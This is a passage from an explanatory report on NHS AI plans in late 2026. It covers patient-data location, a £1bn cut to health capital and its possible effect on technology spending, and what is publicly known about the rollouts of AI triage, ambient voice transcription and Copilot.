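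In the October 2026 Budget, John Healey, the Chancellor, said that when the NHS uses AI to treat patients, "we want that data here", according to Pye. He also announced a "British data centre covenant" with tests for new centres. Keeping data in Britain may protect it from foreign courts or governments, but it does not determine which of a supplier's employees can open a patient's record. A public log of why access was given, and to how many people, would address the Guardian's question more directly.

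### Whether the money will last

On Budget day, HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026) reported that DHSC would lose £1 billion of capital over four years. The Lowdown, a news site that campaigns for the NHS, reported in *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026) that the cut helps to pay for a £15 billion defence investment plan and that most departments are losing 1% of their capital budgets.

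Neither the government nor HSJ appears to have said publicly whether the cut will reduce technology funding. The table shows how different shares of the cut would affect the roughly £4.47 billion of technology capital planned over four years.

| How DHSC shares out the cut | Loss to technology | Share of technology capital |
|---|---|---|
| Technology loses nothing | £0 | 0% |
| Technology loses 1%, the rate for most departments | £45m | 1% |
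| Technology bears a quarter of the £1bn | £250m | 6% |
| Technology bears all of it | £1bn | 22% |

A small loss is more likely than a large one, because DHSC can take the £1 billion from buildings and equipment as well as technology. But those budgets are also under pressure. The NHS's repair bill has passed £17 billion, and a new computer system is easier to postpone than repairs to a leaking ward roof.

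The cut does not directly affect the programme's revenue funding of more than £6 billion. Trusts mostly pay for AVT through annual licences, so if technology loses capital, basic IT such as networks and new record systems would probably lose more than AI tools. The government's rule against using capital for day-to-day costs does not prevent the cut, because the Treasury has moved the money from one department's capital budget to another's.

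Governments have cut health technology spending before. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the previous government had taken £200 million from the NHS App's budget, according to Clover. That was about as much as the App had received in total since 2018. The previous government also cut spending on cyber security. HSJ later reported that a cyber attack had been linked to at least one death, though there is no evidence that the cuts caused the attack.

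These budgets are tempting to cut because the harm takes time to appear. Postponing an upgrade is less immediately noticeable to patients than closing a ward. Staff carry on with slow computers, and the accounts don't list the lost hours separately.

Healey's review of NHS productivity and AI is partly meant to reduce spending. If the reviewers find that AVT saves less time than expected, the Treasury would have a reason to cut the 2028-29 budget when it reopens departments' plans in 2027. If they find real savings, NHS England would have a stronger case for keeping the money. The review would be more useful if the reviewers checked whether trusts had the staff to use the tools properly before blaming the tools for poor results.

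### What had happened by December 2026

NHS England does not appear to have published enough figures to show how far the AI rollout has got since July.

| Tool | Latest public information, September to December 2026 | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage | No update found on the London stage | Patients who have used it |
| AVT | Around 30 registered suppliers; local rollouts and pilots | Trusts and clinicians using it |
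| Copilot | No update found after the October target date | Licences issued and in regular use |

AVT is spreading. *AI Voice Scribes Enter NHS Wards at Scale*, a short blog post by Yesil (2026), says that a Leicester hospital trust began giving it to thousands of clinicians in October, after a pilot with a reported saving of eight minutes per consultation. That is more than five times the reduction in appointment length in the Great Ormond Street study, so it would be unwise to expect the same result across the trust.

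Leeds was at an earlier stage. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reported in late November that a pilot in the emergency department of the city's teaching hospitals had helped to free up clinicians' time. Some senior NHS digital leaders have lost patience with repeated AI pilots and want the health service to concentrate on national use. Their frustration is understandable, but a local trial can still show whether a tool works with a particular hospital's computers and patients.

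Even the organisations promoting ambient voice technology (AVT) remain cautious about it. In November, Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* described the technology's effect on cost and safety as "still not well understood". Four months earlier, the surrounding region had chosen an AVT supplier for more than 70,000 clinicians.

The lack of Copilot figures is harder to excuse than the lack of a national count for AVT, which trusts buy from different companies. Copilot comes from one supplier under one national agreement, so NHS England should be able to find out how many licences it has issued. The number of staff who use Copilot every week would be more informative, because unused licences save no time.
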